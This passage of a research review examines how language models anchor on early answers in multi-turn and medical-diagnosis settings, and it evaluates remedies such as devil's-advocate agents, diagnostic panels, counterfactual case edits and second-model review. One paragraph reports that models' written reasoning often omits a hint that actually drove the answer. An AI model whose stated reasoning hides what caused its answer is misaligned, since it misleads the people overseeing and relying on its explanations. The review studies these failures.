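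On average, 15 models scored 39% lower in these conversations than when they received the whole instruction at once. They kept about 95% of their original score when all the pieces arrived in one message, so splitting up the instruction was not the problem. The models' best attempts were only 16% worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled. The researchers found that models often filled in missing details with assumptions, proposed a full solution too early, and then relied on it too much.

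The strongest evidence that the earlier conversation does harm comes from an attempted remedy in which the user repeated every piece of the instruction in one message at the end of each conversation.

| Model | Pieces one at a time | The same, with everything repeated at the end | All pieces in one message, no earlier conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 50.4% | 66.5% | 84.4% |
| GPT-4o | 59.1% | 76.6% | 90.9% |

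In the last two columns, the model has every fact in a single message just before it answers. The main difference between the columns is the conversation that came before, which lowered GPT-4o's score by 14 points and GPT-4o mini's by 18.

That conversation contains the user's scattered messages as well as the model's answers, so the model's own text may not account for the whole loss. Removing only the model's turns would isolate their effect. Huang and colleagues found in *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) that removing all of a model's earlier turns sometimes does not make the conversation worse. A model therefore does not always need its earlier answers, but this finding does not show that those answers mislead it.

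In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation: the models misjudge what the user wants. A model may answer an incomplete question because it assumes the user expects an answer straight away. If so, clearer instructions would prevent some early answers but would not help a model recover from one it had already given.

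In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) presented 1,035 medical cases over several turns. Waiting until later turns to ask for a diagnosis improved the accuracy of the model's first diagnosis by up to 62.6%. Delaying the request is easy, but it changes two things at once, because the model has more evidence when it first answers and its context contains no early diagnosis of its own.

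Feng and colleagues' findings leave a similar gap. When models had diagnosed a case wrongly and too soon, giving them the missing evidence often led them to rank the right disease first. But *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* explains that the researchers left the model's earlier diagnosis out of the context for that test. Repeating the test with that diagnosis included would show how much it interferes with the model's reading of new evidence.

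### Reasoning written for an answer already chosen

Reasoning that a model writes before its first answer can also be one-sided. The probability that a model produces a certain piece of reasoning and then a certain answer is

P(reasoning and answer given question) = P(reasoning given question) × P(answer given question and reasoning)

If the model favours an answer from the start, that preference can affect both what it writes in its reasoning and how much that reasoning influences its final answer.

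Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for both effects in three small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured each model's initial belief as the probability it gave each multiple-choice option when answering without reasoning, then let it reason and answer again. In their most detailed analysis, of Mistral-7B on common-sense questions, stronger initial beliefs went with shorter reasoning that contained more about the favoured answer and less about why the others were wrong. The model also tended to keep its first answer when it was confident, even if that answer was wrong.

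To test the second effect, Wan and colleagues gave one model another model's reasoning for a different answer. Mistral-7B accepted that answer in 83% of cases when its belief in its first answer was weak, but in only 51% when it was strong. This may not be bias, because an ideal Bayesian reasoner also needs more evidence to abandon a strong belief. Mistral's first answers to these questions were also right 71% of the time, so rejecting a contrary argument was often correct. The results do show that the reasoning in a model's context does not fully determine its answer.

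*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal activity of models deciding whether to use a software tool. A simple classifier could predict the decision from this activity with high confidence, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. Altering the activity that corresponded to the decision changed what the model did in 7–79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the written reasoning often justified the new choice. Because the researchers intervened directly, this is evidence that the internal activity affects the decision, at least for decisions about tool use.

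*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls an answer that is fixed before the reasoning begins a "pre-committed answer". Not all answers are fixed this early. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tracked which answer the model gpt-oss-20b favoured at each step as it worked through mathematics problems. The favoured answer varied at first and then settled. The steps before it settled appeared to help the model choose, while later steps seemed to have no influence on the result.

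Committing to an answer before reasoning is also not always a mistake, since a doctor who recognises shingles at a glance can explain the diagnosis afterwards. None of these experiments on internal activity involved patients, so the idea that models often fix a diagnosis before they reason about it remains a conjecture.

A model's written reasoning can leave out what caused its answer. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models that had demonstrably used a hint mentioned it only 25–39% of the time. Someone reading a model's explanation can therefore miss a bias, as well as wrongly infer one.

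Wording may also contribute to the bias. Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, describe a model's output as a weighted mixture of many unstated interpretations of the prompt. They argue that a leading question such as "What evidence supports the view that MSG is harmful?" gives more weight to interpretations in which the claim is true. An early diagnosis in the model's own text might have a similar effect, but their experiments varied only the user's wording.

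Asking a model to be open-minded had little effect in the experiments on belief entrenchment, the tendency of beliefs to move further in the direction they already lean. He et al. found an average entrenchment score of 0.075 with neither instruction, 0.072 when models were told to challenge their initial beliefs, and 0.082 when they were told to defend them. The margins of error were 0.014 to 0.018, so the three scores are practically the same.

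### Reasoning modes and the first diagnosis

Turning on a reasoning mode would not make a model more accurate if written reasoning merely defended a first guess. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* (Diyasena, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared the fast Instant mode of GPT-5.2 with its Thinking mode on 193 questions from a British exam for doctors. Each mode answered every question three times. Thinking was right in 97.2% of attempts and Instant in 94.8% (odds ratio 1.92 in favour of Thinking). When the researchers instead scored each mode's majority answer to each question, only Thinking was right on six questions and only Instant on one, a difference that could be due to chance.

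Two reviewers labelled the main error in each wrong answer without knowing which mode had produced it. They classed three errors as premature closure, all in Instant mode, and one as anchoring, in Thinking mode. These numbers are too small to compare the modes, especially since all three cases of premature closure came from one question. The reviewers also based their labels on the models' explanations, and the researchers call their account of the causes speculative.

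The number of errors per question is more informative. Instant made 30 errors on 12 questions, an average of 2.5 wrong answers in its three attempts at each. Thinking made 16 errors on 11 questions, or about 1.5 per question. Reasoning barely changed the number of questions that caused errors, but it made the errors on them less consistent. This may be because the model sometimes reasons its way out of a habitual wrong answer, though a few unusual questions could produce the same pattern.

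Reasoning can also lead a model away from a correct first idea. One question was about how a drug had disturbed a patient's salt balance. In two of three attempts, Thinking identified the right mechanism, rejected it as "too trivial" and chose a wrong one. Instant chose the right one twice. This is the opposite of entrenchment, and a remedy that made the model reconsider its first answer more would probably have made the problem worse.

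Comparisons between models are also inconclusive. On mARC-QA, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored only 2 points higher than DeepSeek-V3. In He and colleagues' experiments without added instructions, R1 was less entrenched than V3 in all three subject areas. On contested opinions, for example, R1 scored 0.050 and V3 scored 0.116. But this score measures entrenchment per step, and longer reasoning has more steps. If the slope stays constant, a score of 0.05 widens the gap between two beliefs by 63% over ten steps, about as much as a score of 0.1 does over five.

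Laban and Hayashi found that the performance of the reasoning models o3 and R1 dropped about as much in conversation as that of the other models. The reasoning models' replies were 33% longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions, which the model could later treat as things the user had said. In the cough test, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that "the cough began before she ever took the first dose" but still gave the drug as the cause. Grok rarely solved that case in under 33 seconds and nearly always did when it took longer. More time may have helped, but the runs may also have been longer because Grok had found the conflict in the dates.

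Reasoning mode has helped most when the question already contained all the needed information, as in the British exam. It did not help with triage conversations, and it made most models less accurate in Feng and colleagues' staged cases. In the number-rule games, it raised success but made the tests more one-sided. More reasoning gives a model more chances to detect a contradiction, but it does not supply findings that its questions did not elicit.

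## Devil's advocates, simulated teams and altered findings

Telling a model to challenge its initial beliefs made almost no difference to belief entrenchment. Such general appeals do little for people either. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), the psychologists Lord, Lepper and Preston had students read studies for and against the death penalty. Students asked to be unbiased still favoured the studies that supported their own views. Those asked to consider how they would have judged the same study if its results had pointed the other way became more even-handed.

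Trials with doctors and medical students have had mixed results, though specific tasks tended to work better than general advice. Mamede and colleagues (2010) had junior doctors go back over a case and list the findings for and against their first diagnosis and its alternatives. This reversed much of the loss in accuracy caused by having recently seen a similar-looking disease. Shimizu and colleagues (2013) found that a checklist of diseases to consider helped medical students with difficult cases, while a checklist of general reminders about bias did not. Sherbino and colleagues (2014) taught students to recognise particular biases and make themselves look further, and found no benefit. Lambe and colleagues (2016) reviewed 28 studies of such methods and found that guided reflection helped most consistently. Reflection also gives a doctor more time with the case, so some of its benefit may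 not come from reducing bias.

With language models, a developer can have a second copy of the model do the doubting.

### From 0 of 80 to 61 of 80

*Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Clinical Decision-Making Through Multi-Agent Conversations* (Ke, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of this idea. It used 16 cases in which a cognitive bias had led doctors to a wrong first diagnosis, 15 from published reports and one from an intensive care doctor's own experience. Each description stopped at the point where the doctors had gone wrong. In one case, a real counterpart of the heart failure example, doctors thought an older woman with breathlessness and a cough had heart failure, but she had miliary tuberculosis. She was taking infliximab, an arthritis drug that weakens the body's defences against tuberculosis.

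Copies of GPT-4 Turbo played a medical team. A first junior doctor proposed a diagnosis. A second acted as devil's advocate, pointing out inconsistencies and arguing for alternatives. A recorder summarised the discussion, and the first doctor then gave a final diagnosis and one alternative. Two larger teams had a fourth member, either a specialist who supplied expert knowledge or a senior doctor who looked for biases in the first diagnosis. Every team worked through each case five times. Three human doctors also gave a leading diagnosis and two alternatives for each case.

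| | First diagnosis correct | Correct diagnosis on the final list |
|---|---|---|
| Three agents | 0 of 80 | 51 of 80 (64%) |
| Three agents and a specialist | 0 of 80 | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| Three agents and a senior doctor | 0 of 80 | 61 of 80 (76%) |
| Human doctors | 13 of 48 (27%) | 23 of 48 (48%) |

Ke and colleagues had GPT-4 play the first junior doctor as someone who makes swift assumptions, and did not report how it did on the same cases without a role, so the zeros do not show how it normally performs. The human doctors got 27% right at the first attempt, and it would be surprising if GPT-4 had got none with an ordinary prompt.

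The second column also allows two diagnoses per case, while the first allows only one. In a case of thiamine deficiency, the correct answer was the second choice in two of the five runs. The human doctors' score rose by 21 points when their alternatives counted, without any discussion, so some of the agents' rise probably also comes from counting a second diagnosis.

Memorization may also have helped GPT-4 Turbo, since its training data ran to April 2023 and 11 of the 15 published reports had appeared before 2023. Ke and colleagues added the unpublished case for this reason, but one case cannot rule out memorization.

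The most serious problem is the choice of cases. A devil's advocate can correct wrong diagnoses and spoil right ones:

change in accuracy = (share wrong at first × share of those corrected) − (share right at first × share of those spoiled)

If a model is right 80% of the time and a devil's advocate corrects 30% of its errors, accuracy rises by 6 percentage points. The whole gain disappears if the devil's advocate also talks the model out of 7.5% of its correct diagnoses. In Ke and colleagues' test, every initial diagnosis was wrong, so the method had no correct diagnoses to overturn and could not do any harm. As in BiasMedQA, always rejecting the proposed diagnosis would not have lowered the score.

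In one case that illustrates the risk, a young woman had sudden chest pain, and the description said that her chest X-ray showed nothing acute. The first agent diagnosed a clot in the lung. After discussion, the team with the senior doctor listed the correct diagnosis, a collapsed lung, in all five runs. The agents had only the text, so they had to disbelieve the X-ray report to reach this diagnosis. The report was wrong in this case, but such reports are usually right.

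The experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of the devil's advocate, because all three teams had one and differed only in their fourth member. The team with the senior doctor, whose instructions resemble the warnings against bias that other researchers put into prompts, gave six more correct answers than the team with the specialist. That difference could easily be due to chance, especially since the 80 answers came from only 16 patients.

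### Microsoft's panel and its challenger

Ke and colleagues' agents could argue only about findings they had already been given. A challenger may be more useful when the team can still order tests. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, MAI-DxO, built at Microsoft, and an interactive benchmark of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case starts with two or three sentences about the patient, and other findings are revealed only on request. If the published case lacks a requested result, a second model makes up a plausible one, so that the team cannot infer from a missing result that the test was irrelevant.

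In MAI-DxO, one language model plays five doctors:

| Panel member | Task |
|---|---|
| Dr. Hypothesis | Keeps the three likeliest diagnoses with probabilities, and updates them after each finding |
| Dr. Test-Chooser | Picks up to three tests that best separate the leading diagnoses |
| Dr. Challenger | Looks for anchoring and contrary evidence, and proposes tests that could refute the leading diagnosis |
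| Dr. Stewardship | Suggests cheaper equivalents and vetoes expensive tests with little value |
| Dr. Checklist | Checks that test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent |

After a structured debate, the panel asks questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis. It commits only if its certainty passes a threshold.

Working alone, OpenAI's o3 diagnosed 78.6% of the cases correctly and ordered about $7,850 worth of care per case. With the panel, it reached 79.9% for $2,397. Another set-up, configured for maximum accuracy, reached 85.5% for $7,184. The cheaper panel gained 1.3 points over o3 alone, or about four of the 304 cases, at less than a third of the cost. For a model as strong as o3, the roles seem to have improved the choice of tests more than the final diagnosis. Across models from several companies, the average gain in accuracy was larger, at 11 points.

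Another copy of o3 marked the answers, which could have favoured a system built on o3. Nori and colleagues also had physicians mark a sample. The two sets of marks agreed well, and in most of the few disagreements o3 had been too strict.

In October 2026, Microsoft AI announced newer results, published in *Science*, in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). According to the Korean news report *"Better Than Doctors"* (Park, 2026), MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the 304 journal cases correctly. Generalist physicians diagnosed 22% correctly without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On cases from American emergency admissions, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. Park also relays an objection from the website TechCrunch that in a real hospital, specialists or a team would handle cases as hard as the journal's, not a generalist alone. Microsoft has begun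 a clinical study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of Dr. Challenger, because they test the complete system against one model or against doctors, and the five versions that Nori and colleagues compared differ in how much they may spend. To measure the challenger's effect, a researcher would have to run the same panel with and without it, and count both the wrong diagnoses it corrected and the right ones it overturned. Dr. Test-Chooser already looks for tests that separate the candidates, so the challenger may add little. It could matter more when all three leading diagnoses are wrong, but this is a guess.

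### Changing a finding to see whether the diagnosis moves

A devil's advocate can produce a fluent objection to any diagnosis, whether or not the evidence supports it. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ties the objections to specific findings. Its method borrows a question that teachers ask medical students: how would your diagnosis change if this symptom were absent?

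The system first reads a complete written case, chooses up to five specialists to play, and lists three candidate diagnoses. For each candidate, a specialist picks out a group of findings that supports it and writes an altered version of the case. The specialist may negate, remove, replace, weaken or strengthen a finding, or occasionally insert a new one. Everything else in the case has to stay the same, and a program discards versions that differ too much from the original. The model then diagnoses the altered case.

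The measure of a finding's importance is the Counterfactual Probability Gap:

CPG = | P(original diagnosis, given the original case) − P(new diagnosis, given the altered case) |

Each specialist sees the most informative edits and argues for a diagnosis over several rounds. One extra agent, the independent clinician, takes part without using any edits. If at least 75% of the specialists agree, their diagnosis stands. Otherwise a judge chooses from the original three candidates, so it cannot choose the right disease if that disease was not among them.

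Here is how the gap works for a breathless patient, with invented numbers. The model gives heart failure 80% on the original case.

| Change to the case | Diagnosis afterwards | Probability | CPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Swollen ankles" becomes "no swelling" | Heart failure | 45% | 0.35 |
| "Cough" removed | Heart failure | 78% | 0.02 |
| "Enlarged heart" becomes "normal heart" | Tuberculosis | 80% | 0 |

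The first two rows are sensible. The model's diagnosis depends heavily on the ankles and hardly at all on the cough, which both diseases cause. In the third row the diagnosis changes completely, but the gap is zero because the formula subtracts the probability of one disease from that of another. You et al. partly allow for this when they select edits, by also scoring how different the new diagnosis is from the old one, but the gap can still mislead. In their worked case, an agent changed some findings that supposedly supported a lung injury caused by transfusion, a diagnosis to which the model had initially given a probability of 0.000. After the change, the model chose another diagnosis with a probability of 0.404, and the agent concluded that the findings were important evidence for the transfusion injury.

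Even with a better formula, the gap would measure how much the model relies on a finding, not how much it should. If a model wrongly believes that night sweats point to heart failure, removing them will lower its confidence in heart failure, and the resulting gap will look like evidence for that diagnosis. A likelihood ratio calculated from real patients would not have this problem.

### What the altered cases achieved

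You and colleagues tested seven models on three sets of cases. The first covers four common abdominal diseases and comes from emergency records that Hager and colleagues assembled. The second, MedCaseReasoning, consists of published case reports, many about rare diseases. The third, ER-Reason, consists of other emergency records. They also tested each model with eight other methods, including three older multi-agent systems. The table shows average accuracy over the three sets.

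| Model | One answer with reasoning | Majority of three answers | Best of the eight other methods | Altered cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.8% | 27.1% | 35.4% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.6% | 38.7% | 38.7% | 40.2% |
| m1-7B | 34.6% | 34.6% | 35.2% | 36.8% |
| MedReason-8B | 24.4% | 25.2% | 29.3% | 31.5% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 34.5% | 34.7% | 36.5% | 40.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.7% | 48.5% | 51.1% | 55.2% |
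| GPT-5 mini | 48.5% | 50.5% | 58.1% | 62.1% |

The new method scored highest with every model, which is unlikely to be luck alone. But its lead over the best alternative was only 1.5 to 4.4 points, and the lead was not statistically significant for any single model. Llama's large gain over a single answer has a simpler explanation, because showing Llama five solved examples had already brought its score to 35.4%.

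According to the abstract, the gains were largest in complex and ambiguous cases. The results for the two strongest models fit this claim, since the method's lead over the best alternative was smallest on the abdominal diseases. The average across all seven models does not fit it, because the lead was 3.4 points on the abdominal diseases, 2.6 on the case reports and 0.9 on ER-Reason, where MedGemma did better with solved examples than with altered cases.

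To test what each part of the system contributed, You and colleagues removed parts one at a time and ran Llama on 30 of the case reports. Removing the altered cases caused the largest drop in accuracy, from 43.3% to 23.3%, a difference of six patients. The 30 cases cannot have been typical, since the complete system scored only 22.7% on the main sample of 100 from the same source. Removing the altered cases also removes much of the model's work on each patient, so the test does not show whether they help because of the medical changes they contain or because they add computation. A control could have the specialists make the same number of medically irrelevant edits, such as rewording a sentence.

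The results for DeepSeek-R1 also cast doubt on whether the chosen findings really support the diagnosis. If they do, altering them should lower the model's confidence in it. In the cases where Llama kept its diagnosis, this happened 78.8–89.5% of the time, depending on the set. For DeepSeek on the case reports, it happened 50.4% of the time, which is about chance. DeepSeek stated its probabilities in words because the researchers could not read them directly, and such statements may be too rough for this purpose. Its accuracy on those reports was still 9.3 points higher than with a single answer, but that gain probably did not come from accurately identifying which findings mattered.

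DeepSeek's specialists also changed few diagnoses, 7.3% on the abdominal cases, 8.1% on the case reports and 22.0% on ER-Reason. Llama's specialists changed diagnoses more often on the harder sets. You et al. report that Llama's discussions corrected wrong diagnoses at rates of 32.3%, 12.5% and 12.0% on the three sets, and that right diagnoses turned wrong less often. These rates appear to be shares of the diagnoses that changed, since Llama's specialists rarely changed any on the abdominal cases. If so, most changes on the harder sets did not produce a right answer.

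Their most detailed example concerns a man who had bled into his brain and whose lungs then filled with fluid. A simulated lung specialist first diagnosed acute respiratory distress syndrome, then switched to the correct diagnosis, fluid in the lungs caused by the brain injury. The altered cases may not have caused this change. The neurosurgeon and the independent clinician, who used no altered cases, had both stressed the bleeding and its timing, and the case description stated that nothing besides the brain injury could explain the fluid.

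Two physicians also compared the system's explanations with ordinary ones for 12 cases. They trusted the system's explanation more in 66.7% of their judgements and the ordinary one in 16.7%, though they agreed with each other on only half of the cases. They also marked reasoning faults in categories that the paper groups as related to anchoring, and found nine in the system's explanations and ten in the ordinary ones. This is the study's only direct count of bias, and it shows almost no difference, but the sample is tiny.

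### One misleading voice in the team

In all these systems, agents read one another's messages, so a good objection can correct the team and a bad one can mislead it. In *Modeling Cognitive and Implicit Biases in Multi-Agent Medical Systems for Clinical Diagnoses*, Hassan, Liu and colleagues had copies of GPT-4.1 play a patient, a doctor, a specialist and a source of test results. The doctor could question the patient, order tests and then consult the specialist. The researchers deliberately added one of 22 cognitive biases to the doctor's instructions, but not to the specialist's.

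Without a bias, the team solved 80% of the *MedQA* cases and 52% of those from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Accuracy fell on both sets with every bias.

| Bias in the doctor's instructions | *MedQA* | *New England Journal* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 52% |
| Anchoring | 76% | 44% |
| Confirmation bias | 68% | 48% |
| Overconfidence | 56% | 36% |
| Premature closure | 48% | 44% |
| Bandwagon (following others) | 68% | 24% |

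Each figure comes from 25 cases, so one case equals 4 points, and the fall for anchoring on *MedQA* is only one case. If the score without a bias was high by chance, all 22 falls would also be exaggerated. That may have happened, because a closely related system solved only 58% of the 214 *MedQA* cases from which these were drawn.

An unbiased specialist evidently did not undo the damage. But the study does not show that teams make bias worse, because it does not compare them with a biased doctor working alone. The biases were also written into the instructions, as was the haste of the junior doctor in Ke and colleagues' study. A model told to show premature closure is partly just following instructions, and its errors may be easier or harder to correct than those it makes on its own.

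A human can also mislead the team. Liu, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions*, used a similar team and added an agent that imitated a person interrupting with advice. The advice named a medical specialty and a group of diseases, such as dermatology and skin cysts, and was either right or wrong. The agent gave it when the doctor's working diagnosis was changing most.

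In 50 cases, the team solved 50% without advice, 56% with correct advice and 48% with wrong advice. When the advice included a reason, the team solved 60% with correct advice and still 48% with wrong advice. In one case, the wrong advice was to consider viral encephalitis in a patient with confusion, fever and stiffness. The doctor called it an important possibility but went back to the patient's long use of haloperidol, which pointed to a dangerous drug reaction.

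Wrong advice did much more harm in another experiment with 25 cases. When it came while the doctor was still questioning the patient, accuracy fell from 60% to 32%. Correct advice at that stage left accuracy at 60%, or raised it to 64% when the advice included a reason. The paper's abstract gives the harm from wrong advice as up to 6%, which is lower than the drop in this experiment. Its figure for the benefit, up to 40%, is also doubtful. It appears to rest on a starting accuracy of 19%, compared with which even wrong advice seemed to improve accuracy. No whole number of cases out of 25 gives 19%, but 4 out of 21 does, and 21 is the size of a different group of cases in the same study.

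Correct advice had a drawback too, because the doctor more often settled on a diagnosis early and sometimes skipped the specialist. Wrong advice led to more tests and disagreement. More debate within a team can therefore be a sign that someone has misled it, and a team can agree quickly because it received a hint that happened to be right.

### The same computation spent on one model

A simulated team uses far more computation than a single answer, and extra computation can improve answers without any devil's advocate. A fair comparison would let one model use the same amount of computation, either for longer reasoning or for a vote over many separate answers. Ke and colleagues ran no such comparison. You and colleagues included a vote, but over only three answers. With five specialists and three candidate diagnoses, one edit for each pairing means writing and diagnosing 15 altered cases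 before the discussion starts. Their method's lead over the three-answer vote therefore does not show that altering cases uses the computation better than a vote over thirty answers would.

A larger vote might not close the gap either. Voting did not help with the triage conversations, and for four of the seven models that You and colleagues tested, the majority of three answers scored within one point of a single answer.

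Using extra computation for discussion between agents does not guarantee a gain. You et al. compared three older multi-agent systems with a single reasoned answer on each of seven models, and the multi-agent system did worse in 12 of the 21 comparisons. With DeepSeek-R1, for example, the MAC system scored 42.9% and a single answer scored 48.7%. Altering the cases worked better than these systems, so it may well contribute something that open discussion lacks, but how much of that comes from testing the evidence is still unknown.

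Kim and Torr found the same weakness in debate outside medicine. They had four copies of a small model answer a question, read one another's answers and vote after two rounds. Debate usually lowered accuracy on *TruthfulQA*, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and slanted questions made the results worse. Copies of one model share its errors, so debate can move them toward a wrong answer as easily as away from one. Debate also lowered accuracy on a broad set of exam questions, but it helped two of the three models with yes-or-no questions.

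Their alternative, MoLaCE, works inside a single model. It compares the model's internal activity on pairs of prompts that differ only in slant, and takes the average difference as a direction. Adding some of that direction to the activity pushes the model towards one slant, and subtracting it pushes the model the other way. MoLaCE runs the model at seven strengths, from −3 to 3, and mixes the results at every token:

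P(next token) = sum over strengths of (weight of that strength × P(next token at that strength))

The weights depend on how closely the prompt lines up with the direction. A single strength would not work, because the strength needed to correct a question varies from prompt to prompt.

| Model | Wording of the question | Alone | Debate | MoLaCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | Neutral | 27.0% | 30.3% | 45.1% |
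| Phi-3 Mini | Negative slant | 21.2% | 17.2% | 43.3% |
| Mistral 7B | Neutral | 64.2% | 60.6% | 74.2% |
| Mistral 7B | Negative slant | 52.1% | 37.4% | 79.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Neutral | 48.8% | 33.3% | 51.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Negative slant | 42.7% | 28.3% | 52.1% |

With MoLaCE, the slanted wording no longer lowered accuracy for Mistral or Llama, and it lowered Phi's by only about 2 points. This is good evidence of less bias, because the comparison uses the same questions in different wordings. But accuracy on neutral questions also rose, by 18 points for Phi, so part of the improvement came from something other than reduced bias.

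Kim and Torr say the method needs a fraction of the computation that debate does, which is plausible. The seven versions differ only from the model's middle layer onwards, so they could share the first half of the computation. Each token would then take roughly four times the usual computation, while four agents debating over two rounds write at least eight answers.

MoLaCE needs access to the model's internal activity, so a hospital could use it on a downloadable model but not through an ordinary chatbot. Kim and Torr did not try it on patients. To use it against a model's tendency to stick to its own first diagnosis, a developer would need pairs of cases with the same findings, one with an early diagnosis in the model's context and one without.

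## Keeping a second judgement independent of the first

Copies of one model are poor at catching each other's errors, partly because they have the same training and partly because each reads the others' output. A second opinion from a different model or a doctor can have the same weaknesses. It corrects an error only if the second reader does not make the same one, and a reader who has seen the first diagnosis is more likely to repeat its errors.

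### How much a second reader can catch

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two readers both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and r is the correlation between their errors, then

both wrong = p₁ × p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the first reader is wrong 10% of the time and the second 5%. If their errors are independent (correlation r = 0), both are wrong 0.5% of the time, and the second reader catches 95% of the first reader's errors. At r = 0.3, both are wrong about 2.5% of the time, and the second reader catches about 75% of the first reader's errors. If the first reader shares every error the second one makes, the second reader catches 50%.

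Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true-or-false claims, using classifiers that read each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between the two models from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Correlation accounted for about half of the joint errors, and the rest came from the models' individual error rates. Choosing a more accurate second model can therefore help more than choosing one from a different family.

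When two language models are both wrong, they often agree, even though a diagnosis can be wrong in more than one way. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) cites a comparison of more than 350 models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between accurate models, and between models from the same developer.

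A doctor may give a more independent second judgement than another model would. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasting, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among people. But *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that models may have learned doctors' habits from medical texts. It also points out that having the same kind of bias doesn't prove that a doctor and a model make the same errors. Both may be prone to anchoring but anchor on different patients, so a hospital has to compare their errors on the same cases.

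To stay independent, the second reader should receive the findings without the first reader's diagnosis or interpretation. This may not be enough if the first reader chose the questions. In *CLIMB*, the fresh call to the model was not given the earlier guesses, yet its answers increasingly favoured the first disease as the questions went on.

### A patient who is sure of the wrong diagnosis

In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) tested a system in which one model talks to the patient and another makes the diagnosis. GPT-4o mini played the patient in 1,273 *MedQA* cases. In the ordinary version, the patient gave a full and balanced account. In the other version, the patient believed a wrong answer, stressed whatever fitted it and played down the rest without leaving it out. Each of six models talked with the patient for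 three rounds, then used the record of the conversation to choose one of four answers.

The patient's false belief lowered accuracy in all six models, by 7 to 39 percentage points. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell the most, to 25.0%, the level expected from guessing.

The share of errors that matched the patient's belief ranged from 46.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 81.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Zuo and colleagues compare these figures with the 33.3% expected if errors were spread evenly across the three wrong options. That baseline is too low, because they chose the most plausible wrong answer as the patient's belief, and it would attract extra errors anyway. GPT-3.5 Turbo still seems to have deferred to the patient, since it gave the patient's answer in about 61% of all consultations. The 46.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro is harder to interpret without knowing how often the model chose the same option with an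 ordinary patient.

### Three prompts and a lower temperature

Zuo and colleagues first tried to correct the models with instructions. The table shows, in percentage points, how each instruction changed accuracy with the mistaken patient.

| Model | Watch for the patient's bias | Consider all relevant medical aspects | Separate objective from subjective information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −2.5 | +3.7 | +2.0 |
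| Gemini 1.5 Flash | +0.5 | +5.5 | +2.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | +1.8 | +4.3 | −2.5 |
| GPT-4o | +2.2 | +4.8 | −2.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | −2.5 | +2.5 | −7.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +7.8 | +4.6 | −5.9 |

The instruction to consider everything was the only one that helped every model. It recovered about half of the lost accuracy in GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but much less in the models that had lost the most. The researchers report the prompts' effects only for the mistaken patient, so the same instruction might have raised accuracy just as much with an ordinary patient.

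The instruction to separate facts from opinion did worst, lowering accuracy in four of the six models. This is weak evidence against the principle itself, because the patient's opinions stayed in the context while the model was supposed to set them aside. Fact and opinion are also hard to separate when a patient describes real symptoms selectively.

Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, did not help either. It reduced Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B's performance by up to a further 13.3 points. If the conversation has already made the patient's own diagnosis the most likely answer, a less random model will choose it more consistently.

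### Why the second model helped

The researchers then gave the finished conversation to o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, and let it choose the answer.

| Model that talked to the patient | Own diagnosis, ordinary patient | Own diagnosis, mistaken patient | o1-mini's diagnosis, ordinary patient | o1-mini's diagnosis, mistaken patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 81.0% | 75.5% |
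| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 78.5% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 78.3% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 85.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 77.8% | 67.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 78.5% | 63.7% |

With the mistaken patient, accuracy rose by 9.7 to 38.7 points in five of the six pairings and fell by 1.0 point in the sixth, which used GPT-4o. Zuo and colleagues attribute the gains to separating conversation from diagnosis, and calculate that this restored about 90% to 140% of the lost accuracy in those five pairings. Where the recovery exceeded 100%, some of the gain must have come from something other than undoing the patient's influence.

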